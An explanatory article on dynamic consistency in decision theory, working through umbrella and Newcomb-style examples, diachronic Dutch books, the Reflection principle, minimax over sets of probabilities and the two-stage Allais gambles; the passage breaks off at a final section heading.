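# Can a rational agent with a constant utility function hold inconsistent strategies?

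## Why one utility function seems to leave only one strategy

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that makes choices, usually a person) should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The standard theory describes an agent by its utility function and its probabilities. The utility function assigns a number to every complete outcome, which is a full description of how things might turn out in the respects the agent cares about. Outcomes the agent likes better get higher numbers. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent expects something to happen. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

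An agent facing a series of choices can compare strategies beforehand, or it can wait and compare acts as each choice comes up. A strategy (also called a plan or policy) is a rule that assigns an act to every choice point the agent may reach. If the agent's utility function is constant, meaning that it gives the same values whenever the agent consults it, the timing ought to make no difference, just as a column of figures has the same sum whether one adds from the top or the bottom.

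Yet philosophers and economists know many cases in which the timing seems to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a series of choices a "dynamic choice problem" if it serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seemed to serve them well. Some of these cases obviously arise because the person's preferences changed along the way. The puzzling cases are those in which the utility function seems to have stayed the same.

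Two strategies of one agent are inconsistent when they prescribe different acts at the same choice point, the agent has the same information there under both, and it is not indifferent between the two acts. A diner who likes the fish and the lamb equally, plans on fish and then orders lamb is not inconsistent. Someone who tosses a coin every evening and obeys it is not inconsistent either, because "toss and obey" is a single strategy, even though the acts vary from day to day. And a person who acts one way after good news and another way after bad news may have planned to do so.

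### An umbrella and a forecast

A commuter has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the probability of rain is 0.3. Carrying it gives her a utility of 6 in any weather. Leaving it at home gives her 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

She has a reason to carry the umbrella and a reason to leave it. If it rains, carrying it makes her better off by 6, which is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 when weighted by probability. If it stays dry, carrying it makes her worse off by 4, which is weighted to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. She may still feel torn, but combining the two gives her a single preference, for leaving the umbrella, by a margin of 1. Comparing the expected utility of each option gives the same margin: 0.7 × 10 = 7 for leaving it and 6 for carrying it.

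Suppose she will also hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the day turns out rainy or dry. The probability that the forecast is for rain and it rains is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that the forecast is for rain and the day stays dry is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so she will hear a forecast of rain with probability 0.38. She will hear a dry forecast with probability 0.62, which is 0.56 for a day that stays dry plus 0.06 for a day when it rains. Before she hears the forecast, she can choose among four strategies.

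| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Carry if the forecast is rain, leave if it is dry | 0.38 × 6 + 0.56 × 10 | 7.88 |
| Leave whatever the forecast | 0.70 × 10 | 7 |
| Carry whatever the forecast | 1 × 6 | 6 |
| Leave if the forecast is rain, carry if it is dry | 0.14 × 10 + 0.62 × 6 | 5.12 |

Suppose instead that she makes no plan and decides after the forecast. If the forecast is for rain, her probability of rain rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of about 3.68, compared with 6 for carrying it, so she carries it. If the forecast is dry, her probability of rain falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of about 9.03, so she leaves it. This is what the top strategy in the table prescribes, and the overall expected utility is also the same, since 0.38 × 6 + 0.62 × 9.03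 is about 7.88.

Reflection principles provide a second check on the arithmetic. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post on decision theory, sets them out for belief and for desire. Today's probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities one may have later, weighted by how likely one now thinks each of them is. Today's desirability should equal the average of later desirabilities, weighted in the same way. The commuter satisfies both principles, since her later probabilities of rain average 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10, which is exactly 0.3 without the rounding, and the later values of leaving the umbrella (3.68 and 9.03) average 7.

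### Why the two answers agree in general

Write e for something the agent may observe before it acts, and s(e) for the act that strategy s prescribes after e. The value of the strategy in advance is then

V(s) = Σ P(e) × EU(s(e) | e)

where the sum runs over all the possible observations, P(e) is the probability of observing e, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a, worked out with the probabilities that the agent will have once it has observed e.

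Each term of the sum contains just one of the strategy's acts, so changing what the commuter would do after a dry forecast does not affect the term for a forecast of rain. She can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, which is what she does when she waits for the forecast and then picks the best act. If a strategy prescribed an inferior act after some observation, replacing that act with a better one would raise its term and leave the others unchanged. The new strategy would have a higher value, so the original could not have been the best in advance.

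Observations with probability zero are a small exception. They add nothing to the sum, so the advance calculation doesn't determine what the agent should do after one. The agent is indifferent beforehand to an act it is certain never to perform, even if it would care a great deal about that act after making the observation.

When a strategy involves several choices in a row, we can reason backwards from the last one. Each final choice point adds to the strategy's value the probability of reaching that point times the expected utility of the act performed there. That probability depends on earlier acts and luck, not on the act performed there, so a strategy that is best overall has the best act at every final point it may reach. If we replace each final choice with the value of its best act, the choice before it becomes the final one, and the same reasoning applies to it.

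The proof uses six conditions, and each of them does some work.

1. The utility function is constant and covers complete outcomes. EU must mean the same thing in the advance sum and at the moment of choice. It must also leave nothing out: if the commuter minds looking foolish with an umbrella in the sun, the figure of 6 has to include that already. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* has a related condition on how an agent ranks strategies: given the agent's beliefs, the ranking of two strategies should depend only on the probabilities that they give to the various consequences.

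2. The agent ranks options by expected utility. This is what makes the advance value a plain sum with a separate term for each observation. A rule that judges a gamble by its overall spread, or by its worst result, need not split up in this way.

3. The agent changes its beliefs by conditioning: once it has learned e and nothing more, its new probability for anything is the old probability given e. The commuter leaves her umbrella at home whenever she thinks rain less likely than 0.4. If a forecast of rain moved her only from 0.3 to 0.35, she would leave it on a morning for which she had planned to carry it.

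4. The agent forgets nothing. If the forecast has slipped her mind by the time she reaches the door, she is back at 0.3, and she leaves the umbrella whatever she heard over breakfast.

5. An outcome depends on the act that the agent performs and on the state of the world. It does not depend on when the agent made up its mind, or on what it would have done at some other choice point.

6. The agent has the same account of what an act brings about when it plans and when it acts.

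The second condition assumes that the agent has a utility function, and some preferences don't fit one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher John Broome in which God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome supposes that obeying and saving the boy are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may reasonably turn back. Yet those two choices together are worse than refusing at once, because setting out has already damaged the trust between father and son. No utility function fits these preferences. Refusing at once is better than turning back later, so it needs a higher number, but obeying is neither better nor worse than either of them, so its number would have to equal both. Preferences that run in a circle don't fit a utility function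 either, since no three numbers can each be larger than the next all the way round. An agent with either kind of preferences may well follow inconsistent strategies, but it is not a counterexample to the proof, because it has no utility function.

The fifth condition is easier to overlook, and it can fail even when the utility function stays constant. Suppose the commuter has a friend who judges her character very well. On mornings when the forecast is for rain, he gives her a present worth 6 if he believes that she would also have carried her umbrella on a dry forecast. Always carrying it is now worth 6 + 0.38 × 6 = 8.28 in advance, against 7.88 for following the forecast, and is the best of the four strategies. But on a morning with a dry forecast she cannot get the present, and leaving the umbrella is worth 9.03 against 6 for carrying it. She therefore plans to carry the umbrella on a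 dry forecast but calculates, once she sees that forecast, that leaving it is better, although her utility function has not changed. The proof does not apply, because the term for one forecast now depends on what she would do after the other.

Philosophers state the agreement between planning and acting as a principle called dynamic consistency. In Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a plan is "rationally choosable" if someone who could settle on a whole plan at once, sure of following it, could rationally choose it. It is "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each choice point. The principle is that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable. Schwarz thinks one might expect this to hold when the agent's basic desires about the world do not change, when it updates by conditioning and knows that it does, and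 when it knows that it will choose rationally at every choice point. The last assumption is not among the six conditions, but an agent with several choices ahead needs it, because someone who expects to choose badly at the second step may have reason to avoid the first.

### Two cities and two times

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion much more briefly in the comments on his 2008 blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. The post concerns a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it foresaw the agent would choose. The economist Robin Hanson commented that the puzzle looked to him like a simple case of time inconsistency, in which a person would like to commit ahead of time to something that he will later want to get out of. For example, people would like to commit to punishing those who hurt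 them, but once the harm is done they would rather save themselves the effort. Yudkowsky answered that in his decision theory such inconsistency is "Always Wrong". Hanson replied that game theorists know the phenomenon well and attribute it to the game the agent is in, not to a failure to analyse the game properly.

Yudkowsky then asked his readers to picture time as a four-dimensional crystal. If it would be absurd for the same information X and utility function Y to make A the rational decision at one place in the crystal and B at another, just as two and two cannot make four in Dallas and three in Minneapolis, he saw no reason to accept it for two different times. He added that the agent must not have learned anything in between that changes X, and that its utility function must not be selfish in a way that refers to the present moment, because then Y changes too. An agent that wants cake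 "for me, now" wants something different at noon than at one o'clock, though it would describe its wish in the same words. He also asked about a program whose parts are so far apart that light takes a noticeable time to pass between them, so that they share no common "now". If the right decision varied with the time, would the parts start working against one another?

Another comment objected that strategies which conflict because of a game's incentives are different from preferences that change over time. Yudkowsky agreed, but denied that the distinction helped. He could not see how an agent with a "constant, external utility function" could have inconsistent strategies under any circumstances, because expected utility adds the conflicting incentives up into a single preference. He did not define "external", but he seems to have meant that the utility function is about the world and not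 the agent's own position in it. Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by conditioning. As a Bayesian, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that two valid derivations could give one probability two values, and he saw no better reason to accept "decisional calculations that come out in different ways at different times".

The umbrella example supports his claim, and so does the proof, as long as its conditions hold. His comparison includes some of those conditions: expected utility, a constant utility function, and identical information, which rules out an agent that knew something at one time and has forgotten it at the other. But by itself, "same X, same Y, same decision" applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It applies to a commuter who hears the forecast and then thinks the matter through twice. It doesn't directly apply to a commuter who plans before the forecast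 and acts after it, because her information has changed. The sum that splits into separate terms connects her plan with her act, but this requires conditioning, memory and the last two conditions in the list.

The comparison leaves out those two conditions, and the thread's disagreement is about them. Hanson's punishment case violates the fifth. A would-be aggressor reacts to what he thinks his victim would do if attacked, so the victim's prospects on a peaceful day depend on how he would act on a different day, as the commuter's present did. The commenter zzz2 pointed to the same dependence, noting that precommitment, an act now that constrains a later choice, is worthwhile only if the other party can accurately assess it.

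The sixth condition depends on what X includes. Many decisions, unlike arithmetic, depend on the agent's location. A traveller bound for Chicago heads north from Dallas but southeast from Minneapolis, using the same map. If X includes the agent's knowledge of where and when it is, then an agent with a clock never has the same X twice, and the comparison never applies. If X leaves that knowledge out, the comparison depends on the assumption that the agent's position in time makes no difference to what its acts can bring about, which an opponent may well deny.

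Yudkowsky foresaw this reply. He expected it from causal decision theorists, who hold that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Suppose the predictor makes its prediction at 7:05. A decision at 7:00 can still influence the prediction, but one at 7:10 cannot, so a causal decision theorist would insist that these are two different situations rather than defend inconsistency. One reader answered that this is what strategic inconsistency means, because a rational agent that decides one thing at 7:00 will change its mind by 7:06. The reader is right by the strict definition, since both calculations are about the same act at the same choice point and give different answers. The difference in causal position explains why the agent's answer changes, but the agent has still had two strategies.

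Schwarz examines a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in which the conflict appears although nothing relevant seems to happen between one choice and the next. A transparent box is empty, and an opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and otherwise nothing. The agent takes the opaque box or both boxes, and then, before anyone looks inside, must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

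| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The choice of boxes and the bet can be treated as a single choice among four plans. Whatever the predictor foresaw, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", and taking one and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". A causal reasoner who could choose a whole plan would therefore never choose one with a bet on "right". But once she has taken one box or both, she is almost sure that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she bets on "right".

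If she has only these four plans, none is a stable choice, because settling on any of them reveals the predictor's likely forecast, which makes another plan more attractive. Schwarz therefore adds a fair coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. The one plan she could then rationally settle on is to toss the coin to choose the boxes, then bet "wrong". If she instead chooses step by step, according to the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz favours, she ignores the coin, takes one box and bets "right". When she was comparing whole plans, this combination was unstable because taking both boxes and betting "wrong" looked better. That plan is not available to someone who chooses one step at a time, because once she had taken both boxes, she would be confident that the predictor had foreseen it, so she would not bet "wrong".

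Here the proof fails at the sixth condition. When the causal reasoner compares plans, she gives the two columns the same weights for every plan, because her choice of boxes cannot cause the prediction. After she has taken the boxes, she conditions on her choice as evidence about the prediction. An evidential decision theorist ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on performing them, so her weights depend on her choice from the start. With a nearly perfect predictor, the four plans are then worth close to $125, $75, $25 and −$25, and she can carry out the first without changing her mind.

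Schwarz accepts the mismatch. He argues that an agent controls only what it does now and should treat its future acts like those of another person. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Nobody blames a player for failing to bring about the combination of acts that would suit him best, because he controls only his own act. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues similarly, drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which holds that a person at different times is in principle not a single unified decision-maker.

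If that is so, there are two people, one in Dallas and one in Minneapolis, solving different problems, and they share no single calculation that they could get wrong. But the analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma is imperfect. Each prisoner wants a short sentence for himself, whereas the woman who takes the box and the woman who places the bet want the same dollars for the same person. They disagree only because of the weights. By her own figures, the disagreement also costs her nothing in this case. She expects about $125 by deciding step by step, while the plan with the coin is worth $75 if the two predictions are equally likely.

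## Bets made before and after new evidence

The proof that planning and acting agree assumes that the agent revises its beliefs by conditioning. If the agent revises them in some other way, its plans and acts can conflict even though its utility function stays constant. A bookmaker can sometimes use this conflict to guarantee that the agent loses money, which philosophers use as an argument for conditioning. A similar but simpler argument supports the premise of Yudkowsky's comparison, that one probability cannot have two values.

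### Bets placed at one time

Bayesian coherence first requires that an agent's beliefs at any single moment obey the probability axioms. Every probability is between 0 and 1, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the commuter breaks these rules by giving rain a probability of 0.3 and a dry day 0.8. If she will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, she pays $1.10 for the pair and loses 10 cents, because exactly one ticket will win. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens.

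The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any betting rates that break the axioms. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no bookmaker can do this against rates that obey the axioms, at least if the number of bets is finite.

The commuter won't necessarily lose money. She can refuse to bet, and she would gain ten cents for certain if a confused or generous bookmaker took the other side of both bets. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this sure gain a "Czech Book". Ramsey's main complaint was that the choices of someone with such beliefs would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". The two tickets together are worth a dollar, but the commuter values them at $1.10 because they come separately. On this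 reading, the bookmaker only exposes an inconsistency already in her beliefs.

The examples below assume that every dollar adds the same utility, however many the agent already has. The argument needs this assumption because a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus may accept either of two $2 bets but not both, even though there's nothing wrong with his beliefs.

### Selling a ticket back too cheaply

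The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book with bets made at different times, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the track will be wet tomorrow (E), and a 0.8 probability that her favourite horse will win (H) if it is wet. If she updated by conditioning, she would assign H a probability of 0.8 after learning E. But she follows a different rule, and she knows that it will lead her to assign 0.6 instead.

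Today the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 80 cents. If the track is wet, the ticket pays $1 if the horse wins and nothing if it loses. He refunds the price if the track is dry. He also sells her a side bet for 10 cents, which pays 20 cents if the track is wet. Tomorrow, if the track is wet, he offers to buy back the ticket for 60 cents, which is what she then thinks it is worth.

| | Wet track | Dry track |
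|---|---|---|
| Price of the ticket | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |
| Price of the side bet | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Payment from the side bet | $0.20 | $0 |
| Ticket sold back or refunded | $0.60 | $0.80 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

She loses ten cents whether the track is wet or dry, and whichever horse wins. Each price was fair by her probabilities when she accepted it. Without the side bet, she would lose 20 cents on a wet track and nothing on a dry one, so the side bet only spreads the loss. If her rule had moved her probability above 0.8 instead of below it, the bookmaker would have taken the opposite side of each bet.

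At exactly 60 cents she is indifferent about selling, so the definition of inconsistent strategies does not quite apply. But the bookmaker can afford to offer 65. Today she would plan to refuse that offer, since she thinks the ticket will be worth 80 cents if the track is wet, but tomorrow she will accept it, and she will still lose 5 cents on a wet track and 10 on a dry one. Her plan and her later calculation then prescribe different acts at the same choice point with the same information, although she has only ever wanted money. Yudkowsky assumed an agent that updates by conditioning, so she is not a counterexample to his claim, but she does show that the claim depends on that assumption.

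The bookmaker needs to know only her probabilities and her rule, which she knows too. But the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that she must have settled on the rule in advance. If she has no rule and ends up at 0.6 tomorrow, nobody could have known today which side of the bets to take. (If she gives a definite probability to moving to 0.6, the bookmaker may still be able to guarantee a profit by adding a bet that he wins if she doesn't move.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that the argument counts only against planning to depart from conditioning. Brian Skyrms proved that an agent whose rule is to condition is safe from such schemes.

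An agent can be safe from a Dutch book and still be inconsistent, though. A gambler whose probability drifts to 0.6 without a plan to do so is not open to a certain loss, but she too will sell a ticket that she had meant to keep, accepting 65 cents for it.

### Expecting to have worse beliefs later

Van Fraassen used similar bets to defend a principle he called Reflection. It requires your probability for A today, given that your probability for A at some later time will be r, to be r as well. Reflection implies the averaging rule that the commuter's probabilities of rain satisfied. The gambler violates Reflection if only a wet track would make her later probability for the horse 0.6, because her probability for the horse now, given that it will later be 0.6, is 0.8.

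She could obey Reflection by adopting a better rule, but some people who violate it have nothing to correct. The philosopher William Talbott describes someone who ate spaghetti last night and gives that a probability of, say, 0.99. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten the dinner, her probability that she ate spaghetti that night will be about 0.1. Reflection would require her to give it 0.1 today on the supposition that she will give it 0.1 next year. That is unreasonable, because her forgetting is not evidence about what she ate. Yet a bookmaker could sell her a ticket today for 99 cents that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night, and buy it back in a year for 10 cents.

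In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a man has taken a drug that will make him believe, in an hour, that he can fly. It has no other effect on his mind, and it doesn't enable him to fly. Clearly, he shouldn't think now that if he comes to believe he can fly, he will probably be right. He also has inconsistent strategies in the full sense, since he now plans to leave the building by the stairs but in an hour will plan to leave by the window, thinking it quicker. This conflict could kill him, so he has good reason to lock the window, but no reason to change his current beliefs.

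Several philosophers have tried to explain why a Dutch book should count against the gambler but not against these two. Christopher Hitchcock argues that the bookmaker has to use information that the woman who forgot her dinner lacks. She has presumably also forgotten the bets she made the next day, or she could work out from them what she ate, but the bookmaker remembers them. This explains the spaghetti case but not the drug case, because the drug leaves the man's memory intact. Rachael Briggs proposes instead that some Dutch books reveal incoherence and others only self-doubt, and that Dutch books against people who violate Reflection reveal only self-doubt. *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency* offers another account of what a Dutch book must show, on which the argument for Reflection fails and the argument for conditioning may or may not succeed.

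Briggs's distinction seems right about the examples, even if she doesn't define incoherence precisely, a criticism made in the encyclopedia. The gambler intends to give the news of a wet track less weight than she now thinks it deserves. The man with the drug is predicting a malfunction that he doesn't intend.

### Two people with one bank account

Christensen went further and questioned whether any Dutch book spread over time reveals irrationality. Suppose a wife thinks that a horse will win with probability 0.8 and her husband thinks 0.6. A bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket for 80 cents and buys an identical one from him for 60. If they share a bank account, it is 20 cents poorer whatever happens. Neither need be irrational, since reasonable people can differ. Suppose instead that the wife will herself think 0.6 tomorrow, and that she makes the second bet then. The bets have the same structure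 as before, so it is unclear why they should show that she is irrational.

Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, points out that this objection is a problem for Christensen, who accepts conditioning, because Dutch books over time are the leading support for conditioning. Talbott instead gave up conditioning as a requirement of rationality, arguing that people who know they will forget cannot always expect to meet it.

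One reply is that the gambler's plan is part of her state of mind today. She now gives the horse a probability of 0.8 if the track is wet, but she also endorses a rule that will give it 0.6 if the track is wet. The wife has no such plan for her husband's opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges a tension here but describes it as less like an ordinary contradiction than a violation of the axioms is, because the gambler expects to have the 0.6 probability later but does not have it now.

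Miller accepts Christensen's parallel but draws the opposite conclusion. In computer science, a Byzantine failure occurs when one part of a system produces an arbitrary wrong value and nothing catches the error. Two friends who add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals are such a system if they have nobody to check with, and so is one person who adds it up twice and gets two totals. Miller argues that Dutch books at one time, Dutch books over time and disagreements between equals all require a failure of this kind, so there is no principled reason to hold ideally rational agents only to the standard of avoiding Dutch books at one time. An agent without such failures would meet all three standards, but Miller does not think that it sets a standard for human beings. The diagnosis fits slips of arithmetic better than the married couple. If they started from different but reasonable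 probabilities, as Christensen suggests people may, neither of them has malfunctioned.

His comparison will appeal to anyone who thinks that rationality doesn't constrain how an agent's attitudes and choices at different times fit together. But even the couple have a practical reason to address their disagreement, since they are losing money they both want. They could agree, for instance, that only one of them places bets. The gambler has an even easier remedy, because she can drop her rule without losing anything.

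### The most accurate plan for changing one's mind

Conditioning also has a defence that doesn't involve bookmakers. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013), a blog post, sets out an argument by P. M. Brown in which the agent chooses among updating rules as it might choose among strategies. The proof about the commuter's strategies also applies to her rule for updating her beliefs, so no other rule has a higher expected utility than conditioning, and some have a lower one.

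In *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), Hilary Greaves and David Wallace considered the accuracy of beliefs instead of the utility of acts. They proved that, under certain conditions, conditioning is the only updating rule that maximizes expected "epistemic utility", which depends on the agent's degrees of belief and on how the world is.

A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the horse wins and 0 if it loses. Before she learns anything, the gambler can use her current probabilities to calculate how inaccurate she expects to be on a wet track. If she conditions and holds 0.8, her expected inaccuracy is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she follows her own rule and holds 0.6, it is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. So she expects her own rule to make her less accurate than conditioning would.

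If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 from holding a probability of 0.8 and only 0.20 from being certain that the horse will win, so she could lower her expected penalty by overstating her opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12*, which covers a version of the result, rules this out with its key condition that anyone who has a given set of probabilities must expect them to be more accurate than any others.

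This defence is weaker in one respect than the corresponding one for the axioms, and *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* contrasts the two. For any beliefs that break the axioms, there are others that obey them and are more accurate however the world turns out. The standard case for conditioning shows only that, before the evidence arrives, one should expect conditioning to give more accurate beliefs. If the gambler has moved to 0.6 by tomorrow, she will then calculate an expected penalty of 0.24 for 0.6 and 0.28 for 0.8. The argument gives her a reason to plan to condition, but once she has failed to do so, she will see no reason to change to 0.8.

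### An agent with more than one probability

Sometimes the evidence does not determine a single probability for an event. An agent may then use a set of probability distributions, each a complete assignment of probabilities consistent with the evidence. A popular rule for such agents is minimax, under which the agent finds each option's highest expected loss across the set and chooses the option for which that loss is lowest.

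*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which this rule makes an agent change its mind. Restated with an urn, two-thirds of the balls are red and the rest are white. Every ball also has a letter on it, A or B, but the agent knows nothing about how the letters relate to the colours. Someone draws a ball and shows the agent the letter, and the agent must guess the colour. It loses 1 if it guesses wrong.

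Before the draw, the minimax rule is to guess red whatever the letter. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every distribution in the set, and no other rule can guarantee less, because the letters may be unrelated to the colours. If the letter turns out to be A, then for all the agent knows, every A ball is red, or every A ball is white, so guessing either colour could have an expected loss of 1. Tossing a fair coin to decide has an expected loss of 1/2 in either case, so it is now the minimax choice. The same is true after a B, and the agent can work all this out before the draw.

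The agent has a constant loss function and has conditioned every distribution in its set correctly. The conflict arises because it does not rank options by expected utility. If all the A balls are white, they make up at most a third of the urn, and the B balls must be mostly red. Always guessing red would then do badly on the A balls and well on the B balls. Before seeing a letter, the agent considers both results, but after seeing an A it ignores how the rule would have done on a B. The worst distribution for the whole strategy is not the worst for each of its parts, so the strategy's value doesn't split into separate terms as the commuter's did.

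The change of mind also raises the agent's expected loss. Tossing a coin has an expected loss of 1/2 under every distribution, compared with 1/3 for always guessing red. Before the draw, the agent would therefore accept an extra loss of up to 1/6 to avoid seeing a letter that it could have ignored.

Grünwald and Halpern deny that this is a real inconsistency. They imagine an opponent who picks the distribution from the set. Always guessing red is right both before and after the draw if he has to pick before anyone sees the letter, while tossing the coin is right at both times if he may pick after seeing it. An agent that changes its mind has changed its view of which game it is playing. This is a good explanation, but most agents have no opponent, as they recognize, and merely don't know the probabilities. Such an agent has to decide which worst case to guard against, and if it sticks with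 red, it is refusing to act on its updated beliefs.

The conflict cannot arise if the set has a property that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call rectangularity. The set must contain every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the letters with other members' probabilities for the colours given each letter. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, for such a set, any rule that is best by minimax after the observation is also among the best in advance, and that the converse holds if every distribution gives every letter a nonzero probability. But to make the urn's set rectangular, the agent would have to discard the one thing it knew about the urn and admit all distributions, including those on which hardly any balls are red. It would then be consistent, tossing the coin both before and after the draw.

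The economist Truman Bewley studied agents that prefer one option to another only when it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Before the draw, such an agent prefers always guessing red to tossing a coin. After an A, it has no preference between them because its distributions rank them differently, so it can carry out its plan without acting against any preference. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) reports a "folk theorem" that in Bewley's model dynamic consistency is equivalent to conditioning each distribution separately. However, the agent often has no preference between options, so it has no utility function that ranks them.

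In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) asked what dynamic consistency requires of an agent's beliefs. They began with the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, a set of conditions on preferences that together make an agent behave as if it maximized expected utility with a single probability for each event. Under one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, if you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that an event had happened or that it had not, you should also prefer it before you learn which. Epstein and Le Breton dropped this principle, kept Savage's other axioms and added dynamic consistency. They proved that the agent must then update its beliefs by Bayesian conditioning.

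The theorem does not show that a rational agent must be dynamically consistent or accept the axioms that Epstein and Le Breton kept. For example, an agent with a rectangular set of distributions has no single probability for each event but is consistent about the letters on the balls. It must therefore either violate one of those axioms or be inconsistent about something else it might learn.

### What coherent beliefs leave open

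Coherence constrains what an agent believes and how it revises those beliefs, but it doesn't determine the agent's utility function. Two commuters who hear the same forecast may both assign rain a probability of 0.63, yet one may take an umbrella while the other leaves hers at home because she doesn't mind getting wet. Dutch book arguments can't show which of them is right, because they start from the premise that the agent wants money and apply only to what it should believe.

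Coherence does not provide a rule for choosing acts either. The agent in the urn example updates its probabilities correctly by conditioning but still abandons its plan, because minimax ranks acts by their worst cases. The causal and evidential decision theorists in Ahmed's example disagree about the bet even if they revise their beliefs in the same way. The arguments for conditioning therefore support only the part of Yudkowsky's comparison that concerns probabilities, because decisions also depend on how the agent uses its probabilities and utilities to rank gambles.

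## The Allais gambles played in two stages

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that many people make but no utility function fits. This is one of the most prominent objections to expected utility theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a version with four gambles.

| Gamble | What it pays |
|---|---|
| A | $2,500 with probability 33/34, otherwise nothing |
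| B | $2,400 for certain |
| C | $2,500 with probability 33/100, otherwise nothing |
| D | $2,400 with probability 34/100, otherwise nothing |

Many people prefer B to A, because they would rather not risk ending up with nothing. Yet they prefer C to D, since they will probably get nothing in either case and may as well try for the larger prize. To see that these preferences clash, write u for the utility of a sum of money and count the utility of getting nothing as zero. (This is harmless, because expected utility theory does not fix a zero point.)

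B preferred to A: u($2,400) > 33/34 × u($2,500)

Both sides times 34/100: 34/100 × u($2,400) > 33/100 × u($2,500)

The second line is the condition for preferring D to C. An expected utility maximizer who prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C, whatever utilities the two prizes have.

The reason is that D is a 34% chance of playing B, and C is a 34% chance of playing A. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, someone who prefers one gamble to another should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, provided that he gets the same thing otherwise.

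### The game with the switch

Yudkowsky turns the gambles into a two-stage game. At noon, the host rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player wins nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05, the host checks a switch. If it is at Y, she pays $2,400. If it is at X, she rolls a 34-sided die and pays $2,500 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at Y, and the player can move it before or after noon for a penny each time.

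Before noon, leaving the switch at Y amounts to gamble D and moving it to X amounts to gamble C. The player prefers C, so he pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the die then shows 34 or less, he faces gamble A. He would rather have $2,400 for certain, so he pays another penny to move the switch back to Y. He ends up with $2,399.98, when he could have had $2,400 by leaving the switch alone. If the die shows more than 34, he loses only the first penny.

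His tastes need not have changed. Suppose a player's utility is the number of dollars he wins, and he values a gamble at its expected winnings, less a tenth if there is any chance of winning nothing. Then A is worth $2,183.82 to him and B $2,400, while C is worth $742.50 and D $734.40. Before noon the deduction applies wherever the switch is, because the die may still end the game, so he chooses by expected winnings. Once the die has shown 34 or less, he can avoid the deduction by choosing Y. He would first pay up to $8.10 to move the switch to X and then up to $216.18 to move it back, so the host could charge him far more than two cents.

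This player has a constant utility function and inconsistent strategies. Before noon he plans to leave the switch at X if the game continues, but when it does, he moves the switch. The second condition of the proof that planning and acting agree is that the agent ranks options by expected utility, and he doesn't. So he isn't quite the kind of agent Yudkowsky had in mind in denying that a constant utility function could lead to inconsistent strategies. One could even deny that the player has a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to work out utilities from an agent's preferences among gambles, and no utilities fit this player's preferences. In that sense of the word, the values he assigns to amounts of money aren't utilities, only numbers he uses in his own formula.

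### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

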